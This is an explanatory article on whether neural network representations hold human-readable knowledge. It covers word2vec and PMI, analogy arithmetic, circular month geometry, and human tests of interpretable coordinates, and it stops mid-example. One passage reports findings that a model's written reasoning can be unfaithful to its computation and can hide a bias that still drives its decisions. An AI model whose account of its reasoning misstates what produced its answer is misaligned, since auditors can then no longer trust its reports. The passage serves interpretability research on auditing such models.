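# Human-readable knowledge in neural network representations, from word embeddings to language models

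## What an embedding is and what "readable knowledge" would mean

A neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. It learns from examples through small, repeated changes to the weights. It can work only on numbers, so a word, a sentence or a chess position must first become a list of numbers. Researchers call that list a representation of the item, and when it stands for a word or a passage they usually call it an embedding. The systems that now translate, answer questions and write computer code work on such lists at every step. The lists are clearly useful to the program, but it is much less clear what a person can learn from them, and the answer depends on what counts as reading.

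### Word embeddings

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers can locate a point on a map, and three can locate a point in a room. Three hundred numbers locate a point in a space that nobody can picture, but distance between points works the same way. A word embedding assigns each word a vector in such a space, with the aim of placing words with similar meanings near one another.

A word's position in the embedding space comes from text. Nearly all of this work relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which people use a word define its meaning. Pavlick (2022), in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, traces it to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. In practice, "context" has come to mean the nearby words, because text is plentiful and easy to count. Most papers on the subject quote Firth's line about knowing a word by the company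 it keeps, but his view was broader. Musil (2021), in *Representations of Meaning in Neural Networks for NLP*, points out that Firth treated a word's company as one level of meaning among several.

The simplest way to apply the idea is to count. For each word, one records how often every other word turns up within, say, two places of it. Here are some invented figures, with only five of the many thousands of columns that a real table would need:

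| | purred | milk | barked | engine | oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 41 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 6 | 55 | 2 | 1 |
| carburettor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 17 |

Each row is a vector, and anyone who reads English can read it, because every number has a column heading.

Real tables of this kind are huge and consist mostly of zeros. A word embedding is a compressed substitute, typically a few hundred numbers per word, that approximates the full counts. One can make it by shrinking the table mathematically or by training a small network to predict neighbouring words. The best-known program for such training is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. In its skip-gram variant, each word starts with a vector of random numbers. The program moves along the text, uses the current word's vector to predict the words on either side, and then adjusts the numbers so that the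 words actually there would score slightly higher. A second variant, CBOW, predicts a missing word from its neighbours. The training uses no definitions, but because "cat" and "dog" both often appear near "vet" and "fed", their vectors receive similar adjustments and move closer together. Because of the statistics of word counts, some directions in the space also acquire a meaning.

Suppose the vectors had only five numbers each. Training might leave "cat" at

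(0.2, −1.1, 0.6, 0.0, −0.9)

with "dog" at (0.3, −0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −1.0) and "carburettor" at (−0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 1.2, 0.3). The distance from "cat" to "dog" is then about 0.33, and from "cat" to "carburettor" about 2.5, which is as it should be. Yet nobody can say what the −1.1 stands for. The column headings went missing in the compression. Worse, there may never have been a fact of the matter about that one number. Musil notes that the random start makes the vectors come out different every time one trains the model, and that the individual coordinates have no interpretation fixed in advance. One can also turn the whole cloud of points, as one turns a map on a table, and so change every number without changing a single distance. A vector taken alone tells a reader nothing. Whatever there is to read lies in its position among the others.

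### Hidden states and sentence embeddings

A word embedding is the same in every sentence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share one vector. Language models, networks that learn to predict missing or upcoming words, use a stack of layers to give a word different vectors in different contexts. The bottom layer looks up an embedding for each word. Each layer above it computes a new vector for each position in the text from the vectors in the layer below, including those at other positions, so the two uses of "bank" have different vectors after a layer or two. These computed vectors are called hidden states or activations. The network computes its prediction from the top layer.

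A network's hidden units lie between its input and its output. They represent neither, so the training examples never specify what values they should take (Smolensky 1988, *On the proper treatment of connectionism*). Training sets those values indirectly. The standard method, back-propagation, compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts every weight to reduce the difference (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams 1986, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*). What the hidden units come to respond to is a by-product of this process, so researchers have to investigate it afterwards.

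Researchers can record all of a neural network's hidden states exactly, but making sense of the numbers is difficult. A sixty-layer network that processes a thousand words produces about sixty thousand hidden states, each perhaps thousands of numbers long. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, speaks of "an embarrassment of data" and contrasts it with neuroscience, where it can take five years to look at a handful of neurons.

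Hidden states differ from weights in how long they last. Smolensky places a network's knowledge in its connection strengths, which stay the same from one text to the next after training, while a hidden state lasts only as long as the current text. When a language model processes a recipe for soup, its weights may well hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but its hidden states may show no trace of it. Researchers who read hidden states therefore find only the knowledge that a particular text activates. Word embeddings blur this distinction because they are representations of words and also weights, those of the bottom layer.

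A sentence embedding is one vector for a whole passage. The simplest method adds up the word vectors, which gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same result. Pavlick describes two better methods. SkipThought (2015) trains a network to predict a sentence from a neighbouring one, and InferSent (2017) trains a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Because the vector always has the same number of entries, a computer can compare any two passages whatever their grammar, which is why search systems rely on such vectors. A long passage also gets no more entries than a short one.

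### Concepts spread over many units

The easiest network to read would have one unit per concept, such as one for "cat" and another for "dog". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and grant that it is easy to understand, since the structure of the machine mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This greatly increases capacity, since five on/off units can represent five concepts locally but can form thirty-two different patterns.

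Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, stresses that such networks also generalise automatically. When training changes the weights to learn a new fact about one concept, the change also affects concepts with similar patterns. For example, training a network on the fact that cats get fleas moves its output for dogs some way towards the same answer. In earlier demonstrations, an experimenter had to pick suitably similar patterns by hand. Hinton instead trained a network on simple statements about who was related to whom in two families, one English and one Italian, and the patterns it learned made explicit some of the features that organised the data.

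Distributed representation makes it hard to understand a network by labelling its units one at a time. Smolensky argued that ordinary concepts correspond to complex patterns of activity, while single units stand for something finer, which he called subsymbols. His example is a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. People describe this task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units respond to features like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" is a large pattern over these features. He also proposed that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally feasible only at the level of the units, so any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

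If he was right, people can describe a network in words only approximately, but most useful descriptions of anything are approximate. He said he was formulating a hypothesis and leaving the case for its scientific merit to others. The hypothesis was about human intuition, which he modeled with networks. Whether it holds for a given language model has to be tested.

### What "explicit" could mean

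Hinton's result depends on the word "explicit", which is hard to define. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh examined the term in *When is Information Explicitly Represented* (1990). One of his examples is the expression "cube root of 125", which fully determines the number 5 but does not represent it explicitly until somebody works it out.

The natural model of explicit information is print on a page. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, reports four criteria that Kirsh drew from it: a word has a definite location, it keeps its meaning when moved, its meaning is definite, and a competent reader understands it immediately, without translation. A distributed vector meets the first three criteria poorly. Kirsh warned against applying this model to minds. He instead considered information explicit to the degree that a system can access and use it quickly, ideally in time that does not grow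 with the size of the problem. Taken literally, this standard would exclude most printed prose, because long sentences take longer to read than short ones.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the opposite position, that a content is explicit only if a distinct physical item encodes it by its form, as a written symbol does. Steiner criticizes both views. Fodor's condition is too strict because brains do not seem to store contents in separate items, and an access test blurs the difference between information that a system could call up and information that is active in it now. Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content at that moment. Such structures may share parts, as long as no two coincide entirely. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also seeks a middle ground, combining a structural requirement with the view that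 explicitness comes in degrees.

The access view is more useful for reading networks because it can be turned into a measurement and because Herbert Simon, an economist and artificial-intelligence pioneer, had given it a clear form. Waszek (2023) reconstructs his argument in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*. In the example, a rectangle ABCD has AB twice as long as BC, and E and F are the midpoints of the long sides AB and CD. The question is whether the line EF crosses the diagonal AC inside the rectangle. Answering it from the words alone, with the axioms of geometry, takes a laborious proof, while anyone with a drawing can see the answer at a glance. Simon called the description and the drawing informationally equivalent, since a procedure can turn either into the other, but computationally different.

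Waszek adds the correction that a drawing is easier only for someone who uses it in a certain way, so the comparison is always between representations together with a way of using them. The same applies to a hidden state. The next layer of the network computes mostly weighted sums, so information that lies along one direction is immediately available to it, but a person looking at the same four thousand numbers can't see that information.

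### Four questions

Tree rings hold information about past rainfall, but a tree doesn't know about the weather. To count as knowledge, information must at least guide what its owner does. Smolensky lists further properties of the knowledge that people share in sciences and laws: many people can access it, different people can check a conclusion and agree, and a novice can apply it with little experience of the subject. He contrasts it with an expert's intuition, which belongs to one person, depends on long practice and may be hard to put into words. What a trained network learns is more like the expert's intuition, and making it readable would mean turning some of it into the shared kind of knowledge.

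We can ask four separate questions about the information in a vector. Is it *recoverable*, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, can extract it? Is it *simply organised*, meaning that a simple rule is enough to extract it, such as measuring how far the vector lies along one direction? (A direction here is a weighted combination of the coordinates. Researchers often find one by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors.) Is it *used*, meaning that altering it inside the vector changes the network's output as predicted? Is it *readable*, meaning that a person can say what the vector or some part of it stands for and be right on new cases? For example, someone who labels a direction "cats" after looking at a dozen examples has misread it if "hamster" scores just as high.

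Information can be recoverable without being readable. A computer with the key can recover every word of an encrypted book, but no one can read the pages until they are decrypted, not even the key's owner. The information in a railway timetable with labelled rows and columns is recoverable, readable and simply organised, but reading it doesn't show whether the trains follow it. To find out, one would have to change a departure time and see whether the train then leaves at the new time. The five numbers for "cat" fall somewhere between the encrypted book and the timetable. With a few subtractions, a computer can work out from them that "cat" is close to "dog", but a person can learn nothing from them without the computer.

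The answers affect how far people can trust a system whose workings they did not write. Many current models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer. Bau, in the Persuasion interview, thinks this text is well worth auditing but warns that it is one more output of the network, and that studies have found it not wholly faithful to the underlying computation. Developers also train models not to produce offensive or biased text, and he points out that this training can remove bias from the written reasoning while the bias still affects the result. To check for that, an auditor has to look at the hidden states. Bau reduces the task to finding out what a network knows and what it uses. The auditor needs both because a hidden state may contain a loan applicant's sex without the decision depending on it. If the decision does depend on it, the written reasoning may never mention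 it.

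## Why word statistics produce meaningful directions

Word embeddings develop directions for royalty and gender without being explicitly trained to. These directions follow from the quantity that the training program fits. For word2vec, researchers have shown mathematically that this quantity is an older measure of how strongly two words are associated.

### The table that word2vec compresses

Raw counts measure association badly, because "the" turns up next to nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought into language research in 1990, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

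PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here w is a word, c is a word in its context, P(w, c) is the share of all word–context pairs in the text that consist of these two, and log is the natural logarithm. If "snow" makes up 1% of all context words but 4% of those around "Canada", the PMI of the pair is log 4, about 1.39. A PMI of zero means the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

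Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec fits this measure without computing it. They analysed the skip-gram variant with negative sampling, a training shortcut. The program keeps two vectors for every word, one for when it is the current word (w) and one for when it is context (c). For each real pair in the text, it draws k random context words and adjusts the vectors to tell the real pair from the random ones. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w·c). The dot product w·c is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

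Take a single pair and write x for its dot product. Suppose the pair occurs n times in the text. It will also come up by accident among the random draws, about r = k × n(w) × n(c) / N times, where n(w) and n(c) are the counts of the word and the context and N is the number of pairs in the text. The part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

n log σ(x) + r log σ(−x)

The first term pulls x up and the second pulls it down. They balance where the derivative is zero, at n σ(−x) = r σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, the balance point is e^x = n/r. Taking logarithms and writing r out in full gives

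w·c = log [ n × N / (n(w) × n(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec compresses the familiar table of counts after all, with a shifted PMI in each cell instead of the raw number.

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. The vectors used in practice are far too short. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533. With k = 5, vectors of 100 numbers were 39.3% away from the best possible value of the objective, and vectors of 1,000 numbers were 7.13% away. Short vectors can't fit every pair exactly, and the objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones.

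### Why single coordinates mean nothing

This objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, and rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product. For example, (3, 1) and (2, 4) have the dot product 10. A quarter turn makes them (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and the dot product is still 10. In general, (Rw)·(Rc) = w·c for every rotation R. Rotating all of a trained model's word and context vectors together therefore does not change how well it fits the text, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning.

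If the step from "man" to "king" is parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen", it stays parallel when the embedding space is rotated. That shared step can therefore have a meaning, even though a single coordinate cannot.

Word2vec gives words and contexts separate vectors, so one can stretch all the word vectors along some direction and shrink the context vectors along it by the same factor without changing any dot product. Stretching does change the distances between words, so the objective alone doesn't determine which words are neighbours, although parallel steps stay parallel. Levy and Goldberg point out that the objective has no bias toward either set of vectors. They also found that when one factorises the table directly, splitting it evenly between words and contexts works much better on tests of meaning, though they had no theoretical explanation for this.

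### King, man, woman and queen

The best-known property of word vectors is that king − man + woman lands near queen. To see why, subtract Levy and Goldberg's formula for "man" from the one for "king", with the same context word c in both:

(king − man)·c = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [ P(c | king) / P(c | man) ]

P(c | king) is the share of the context words around "king" that are c. The log k and the overall frequency of c cancel, so the dot product of king − man with the vector for c depends only on the ratio of P(c | king) to P(c | man). If, for every context word c, this ratio equals the ratio of P(c | queen) to P(c | woman), then queen − woman has the same dot product as king − man with every context vector. The two differences must then be identical, as long as the context vectors span the whole space, which is a safe assumption with thousands of contexts and a few hundred dimensions.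 Rearranging gives king − man + woman = queen.

Here is an invented table with 100 context words counted for each of the four words:

| | throne | beard | gown | street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 30 | 24 | 6 | 40 |
| man | 5 | 12 | 3 | 80 |
| queen | 30 | 6 | 24 | 40 |
| woman | 5 | 3 | 12 | 80 |

"King" co-occurs with "throne" 6 times as often as "man" does, with "beard" and "gown" twice as often, and with "street" half as often. The same ratios hold between "queen" and "woman". The PMI values with "beard" are 0.758 for "king", 0.065 for "man" and −1.322 for "woman". Subtracting the "man" value from the "king" value and adding the "woman" value gives −0.629, which is the PMI of "queen" with "beard". The same sum on the raw counts gives 24 − 12 + 3 = 15, but the count for "queen" is 6. The arithmetic works on PMI values because they are logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal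 differences.

Real text fits this pattern only approximately. "Queen" also occurs near "hive", and "king" hardly ever does, so the "hive" column breaks the pattern and the sum misses its target slightly. The answer in an analogy test is the word whose vector lies nearest to the sum, so a near miss can still count as correct.

The argument so far assumes a perfect fit to the PMI table. Several papers drop this assumption or work out exactly what follows from it. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora et al., 2016) models text as generated by a hidden topic vector that drifts slowly at random. At each moment, the most likely words are those whose vectors point the same way as the topic vector. Under this model, dot products approximate PMI even when the vectors have few dimensions, but only if the word vectors are spread fairly evenly in all directions. *Analogies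 Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) does not assume a topic model. It defines one group of words as a paraphrase of another if nearly the same context words surround both, so the analogy holds to the extent that "king" with "woman" paraphrases "queen" with "man". Error terms measure how far real text departs from this. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) keeps the assumption of a perfect fit and derives conditions under which the arithmetic is exact. One is that a frequency-adjusted PMI is the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman.

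None of these assumptions is quite true. The assumption of a perfect fit is plainly false for the vectors that Levy and Goldberg trained, and error terms help only if someone can show that they are small. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) instead propose a source for the equal ratios. If a few yes-or-no attributes, only weakly correlated with one another, determine which words occur together, then analogies can be solved by vector addition. "King" and "queen", for example, would differ in one attribute and share the rest.

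### What word2vec learns, and in what order

Levy and Goldberg's formula describes the target, and short vectors cannot reach it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out where they end up instead. They replaced the training objective with a polynomial that matches it near zero, where the vectors start, chose weights that make every word pair count equally, and gave each word a single vector for both roles. With these changes, training amounts to approximating the following table by dot products between word vectors:

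M(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ]

M is close to PMI for ordinary pairs. For "king" and "throne" in the invented table, PMI is 0.54 and M is 0.53. They differ sharply for pairs that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity and M is −2. A least-squares fit to PMI mostly fits these pairs, at the expense of the others. On a standard analogy benchmark, the best fit to M with 200 numbers per word answered 66.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for the same kind of fit to PMI.

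The table M breaks down into independent patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λ. Training picks them up one at a time, strongest first. If the vectors start with a tiny variance s² along a pattern, that pattern emerges after a time of about

(1/λ) × log(λ / s²)

so a pattern twice as strong appears in roughly half the time. The cloud of word vectors begins as little more than a point, stretches along one direction, then along a second, and so on until the dimensions run out. Vectors of 200 numbers hold the 200 strongest patterns, and stopping the training early has the same effect as using shorter vectors.

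Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on two billion words of Wikipedia and listed the words nearest to each pattern. The first pattern was near personal names (tom, jones, david, frank), the second near government and council, the third near located, adjacent and north, and the tenth near offensive, combat and artillery. The words nearest the hundredth included doctor, bar, lives, disc and oregon, which fit no single label. So a word-embedding space does have some special directions, determined by the training text, and the strongest are readable.

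Gender and tense are not among these patterns. Karkada and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's in about thirty pairs such as "went" and "going", and the differences behaved like one shared direction plus random noise. The shared direction was made up mostly of a few strong patterns, many of them related to history or change over time. As training added patterns, the shared direction at first became easier to distinguish from the noise, then began to get harder. A direction for past tense is thus an average over noisy examples, and its sharpness depends on the size of the model.

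Later papers extend this analysis to other tasks and structures. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that concepts also emerge as principal components of the training statistics in next-token prediction, the task on which language models are trained. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studies nested categories, such as "dog" within "animal". It observes that words close together in WordNet, a database of such relations, occur together more often. It proves that when this holds, the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence statistics separate broad branches of the hierarchy, and weaker patterns separate finer ones.

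### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers expect the hidden states of large language models to have the same kind of geometry. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's space, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count it among the core hypotheses of their field. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, defined it precisely using pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". A concept has a linear representation if the differences within all pairs that differ in that concept point the same way. Park and colleagues also argued that ordinary angles and distances are the wrong measure in such a space, and constructed a different dot product for it. Their reason is similar to the stretching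 argument above, since a model's predictions fix only the products between its hidden states and its output word vectors.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe a stronger version, which holds that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a hidden state is a sum of a few of these representations from a very large set. They dispute the first claim. For example, if the days of the week were arranged on a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours, whereas a circle can place them next to each other.

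Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes with sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They grouped features that point in similar directions and plotted the hidden states that each group reconstructs. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months appeared in calendar order around a circle. The researchers also tested whether a two-dimensional shape was more than two separate features drawn on one plot. Latitude and longitude count as separate features if they vary independently, and so do two alternatives that never occur together. A circle passes the test because no rotation of the axes splits it in either way. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the days ranked 9th on their measure of this property and the months 28th.

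A circle is still linear in a weaker sense, because it lies in a plane that a linear rule can pick out, but it does not fit the idea of one concept per direction.

### Why months form a circle

The theory of word statistics accounts for the circles too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the gap between them. March and April are to each other as August and September are. If one renames every month as the next one, the table of month pairs therefore stays the same. The dot products between month vectors reproduce that table, so some rigid turn of the space must carry each month's vector to the next, and twelve such turns must bring January back to its place. The simplest turn of this kind is 30 degrees in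 a plane, which puts the months on a circle. In full, month number m has the coordinates

a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

and the sizes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster, because association fades smoothly as the gap grows. A plot of the two strongest dimensions shows a plain circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same mathematics predicts an open, rippled curve, and it also explains why a linear rule can read off a year or a place's latitude. The predicted shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

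When the researchers deleted all 144 month–month entries from the Wikipedia table, vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months in a circle in the right order (the researchers left out May, an ambiguous word). The circle survived because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" goes with December, for example, and "beach" with August. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, could not restore the circle. Chiang and colleagues had found in 2020 that analogies also survive the removal of every sentence in which the two words of a pair occur together.

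### From the statistics to a particular model

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a ring, the arc between Monday and Tuesday may not represent Monday evening. Engels and colleagues did find that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday in Mistral 7B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between days represent times of day, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. They then pushed the hidden state halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring's plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier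 or 1.1 hours later.

Names of days in ordinary web text also clustered around seven points once the researchers had subtracted the shift common to all seven days in each context. The days therefore do have a circular order, but the arcs between them appear to have no meaning. Gupta and colleagues note that days of the week are a discrete concept, and that colour, for example, might give a different result.

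The proofs cover word embeddings, and extending them to language models relies on the similar shapes found in both. *Beyond Co-occurence* (2026) addresses a problem with this extension. A language model predicts the next word from a long passage, and long passages almost never repeat, so two different passages seldom have any recorded next word in common. The PMI argument depends on this kind of overlap, yet language models still learn that "red" is more like "blue" than like "circle". The theory gives a good reason to look for a direction or a circle in a given model, but only measurement can establish that it is there.

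To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave three of them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 125 of the 144 month questions right and Llama 3 8B got 143. In these two models, the researchers moved the starting day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state at that word with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole hidden state from a different question, which is strong evidence that the circle carries the information used for the sum. The experiment does not show how the models compute the sum. Gupta and colleagues cite a later paper by Feucht and colleagues (2026), subtitled *Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts*, as showing that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without computing on that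 circle.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, and random guessing would get about 12.

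## What people can read in word vectors

The theory of word statistics predicts that meaning lies in directions and that single coordinates, which change with every rotation of the space, mean little. Researchers can check this in trained vectors by sorting the vocabulary by a single coordinate, or by position along a direction, and looking at the words at the ends. But people find a theme in almost any list of words, so researchers have built tests in which a reader's answer can be wrong.

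### Single coordinates

The usual test of whether people can interpret a coordinate is word intrusion, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for a different kind of language model. The tester picks a few words with high values on the coordinate, adds one with a low value, and shuffles them. Somebody asked to find the added word in "curriculum, exam, dessert, students, training" will pick "dessert" because the other four share a topic. If the high-value words share no topic, the person can only guess.

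Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, gave this test to five people. The vectors came from GloVe, a widely used program that fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. Each of the 300 coordinates supplied one question with five words, four with high values on that coordinate and one with a low value. The participants averaged 85 right answers (28%), compared with 60 (20%) expected from guessing. Arbitrary axes would probably do about as well, because related words sit close together in the space and a few of them are likely to lie at the far end of any axis.

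Human judges are slow and expensive. In an earlier paper, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, replaced them with a fixed collection of 6,559 words in 110 categories, among them metals, cooking, animals and jobs. For a coordinate i and a category j that has n words, the score is

score(i, j) = 100 × (category words among the 5n highest words on coordinate i) / n

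They computed the same score for the 5n lowest words, kept the best result over all categories and both ends, and averaged over the coordinates. So if a category has 20 words and 12 of them are among the top 100 words on a coordinate, the coordinate scores at least 60. GloVe's average was 12.0. Vectors of random numbers scored 5.1, which is above zero because the measure keeps the best of 220 scores for each coordinate. A few coordinates were much clearer than average. The second coordinate picked out the sciences, but the forty-fifth mixed sciences with housing and rooms, and the sixth was weakly related to many categories.

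Perhaps a topic needs several coordinates at once. In *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) looked for such groups using 365 people's ratings of how similar pairs of sports, birds, professions and so on were. For each of eight categories, an algorithm kept the GloVe coordinates that best reproduced the ratings, usually 20–40% of the 300. On words not used to choose the coordinates, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for furniture and from 0.20 to 0.37 for birds, but only from 0.38 to 0.42 for fruit. The kept sets had little in common, with no coordinate kept for more than six of the eight categories and 220 kept for three or fewer.

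Knowing which coordinates matter for sports still doesn't tell a reader what they represent. To find out, Flechas Manrique and colleagues took the main line of variation among the sports in the reduced space, which had team sports at one end and walking, running and ballet nearer the other. They then went back to the text to search for words whose association with each sport followed the same order, and found "men's", "women's", "international", "federation" and "championship". These words offer a plausible interpretation, but they came from the text, and the vectors only supplied the order used in the search.

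### Coordinates with names

The coordinates of ordinary word vectors are arbitrary because the vectors can be rotated freely. Making the vectors sparse, so that most of their numbers are zero, removes this freedom because a rotation would fill in the zeros. Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell did this in 2012 by factorising the co-occurrence table under a sparsity constraint, while also forbidding negative numbers. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues instead started from ready-made vectors and used sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. With either method, each word has only a few active coordinates. Both groups ran the intrusion test, and people spotted the intruder more often in the sparse vectors than in ordinary ones.

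Sparse coordinates don't come with names, so a person still has to guess what each one means from its top words. In a 2018 paper, Şenel and colleagues chose the names first. They drew 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as WARFARE, FOOD and TEACHING, and assigned one to each coordinate. They then trained GloVe with its usual objective plus a penalty whenever a word from a group had a low value on that group's coordinate. Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary belonged to any group, and the penalty acted directly on fewer than 0.05% of the numbers in the word vectors.

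Words outside the thesaurus groups rose too, because GloVe kept placing related words near one another. "Guerrilla", "insurgency" and "mujahideen" all reached the top of the WARFARE coordinate, although none was in its thesaurus group. The five judges now found the intruder for 212 of the 300 coordinates, or 71%, with individual scores between 170 and 242. The method failed in places. The words near the top of TASTE included "polish", "kraków", "warsaw" and "przeworsk". The thesaurus lists "polish" there in the sense of refinement, but the training text had no capital letters, so the same word also stood for the nationality, and the names of Polish cities rose with it.

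Readable coordinates would be of limited use if the vectors then did their job badly. Şenel and colleagues therefore compared several methods on analogy questions, which the next part describes, and on agreement with human ratings of how similar two words are:

| Vectors | Numbers per word | Analogies right | Correlation with similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe | 300 | 71.0% | 0.552 |
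| GloVe with thesaurus coordinates | 300 | 71.2% | 0.579 |
| Sparse coding (Faruqui's method) | 3,000 | 54.5% | 0.538 |
| SPINE, a sparse autoencoder | 1,000 | 12.6% | 0.207 |

The SPINE figures are probably unfair to the method, since its inventors had demonstrated it on 15,000 words, not nearly 300,000. Still, both rows show that sparsity hurt performance, while naming the coordinates during training hurt it very little. Naming them afterwards can hurt it much more. The researchers took finished GloVe vectors and measured each word against the average vector of every thesaurus group. The result scored about as well on their category measure as the specially trained vectors (64.95 against 65.19, on a looser version of the measure), but it answered only 12% of the analogies about meaning and 20% of those about grammar.

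*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that also works on finished vectors and avoids most of that loss. It uses 1,468 pairs of opposites, such as hot–cold and soft–hard, and takes the difference between the two word vectors in each pair as a direction. It then expresses every word as a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights are the word's new coordinates. Because there are more directions than numbers in the original vector, many sets of weights produce the same vector, and the method uses the set with the smallest weights. No information disappears, because the weighted sum returns the original vector, but distances between words change. Accuracy on analogies fell from 74.0% to 70.4% for word2vec and from 75.1% to 72.7% for GloVe. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose for GloVe on seven of nine test sets and fell for word2vec on eight.

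Mathew and colleagues tested whether the new coordinates make sense to people. They showed three annotators 100 words, each with ten pairs of opposites. Five pairs had the largest weights for the word, and five came from the lower half of the ranking. The annotators chose the five pairs that described each word best. Their top choice was among POLAR's five 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and their top two were both among them 67% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. All five choices matched POLAR's only 9% of the time, but the annotators also agreed with one another on only two or three pairs per word.

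For individual words, the output mixes relevant and irrelevant pairs. The top five pairs for "star" include actor–cameraman and sky–water, which reflect two senses of the word. Those for "phone" include mobile–stationary, but also dumb–philosophical. A reader who knows what a phone is can ignore the second pair, but someone using the vector to learn about an unfamiliar word would have no way to tell which pairs are relevant.

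### The analogy test

Directions in word vectors became well known through analogies. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that they could answer almost 40% of a set of grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", by adding and subtracting word vectors from a neural network. A larger set, published with word2vec that year, has 8,869 questions about meaning ("Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what?") and 10,675 about grammar ("run is to running as walk is to what?"). Because the answer may be any word in the vocabulary, random guessing gets almost none right, while good vectors now score above 70%. These results seemed to show that relations such as "capital of" are directions that anyone can read from the vectors.

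The scoring has a rule that is easy to overlook. The program computes king − man + woman and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. (The cosine compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) But the rule bars "king", "man" and "woman" as answers. An invented example with two numbers per word shows how much this can matter:

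man (1.0, 0.2), woman (1.0, −0.2), king (5.0, 0.4), queen (4.6, −0.6)

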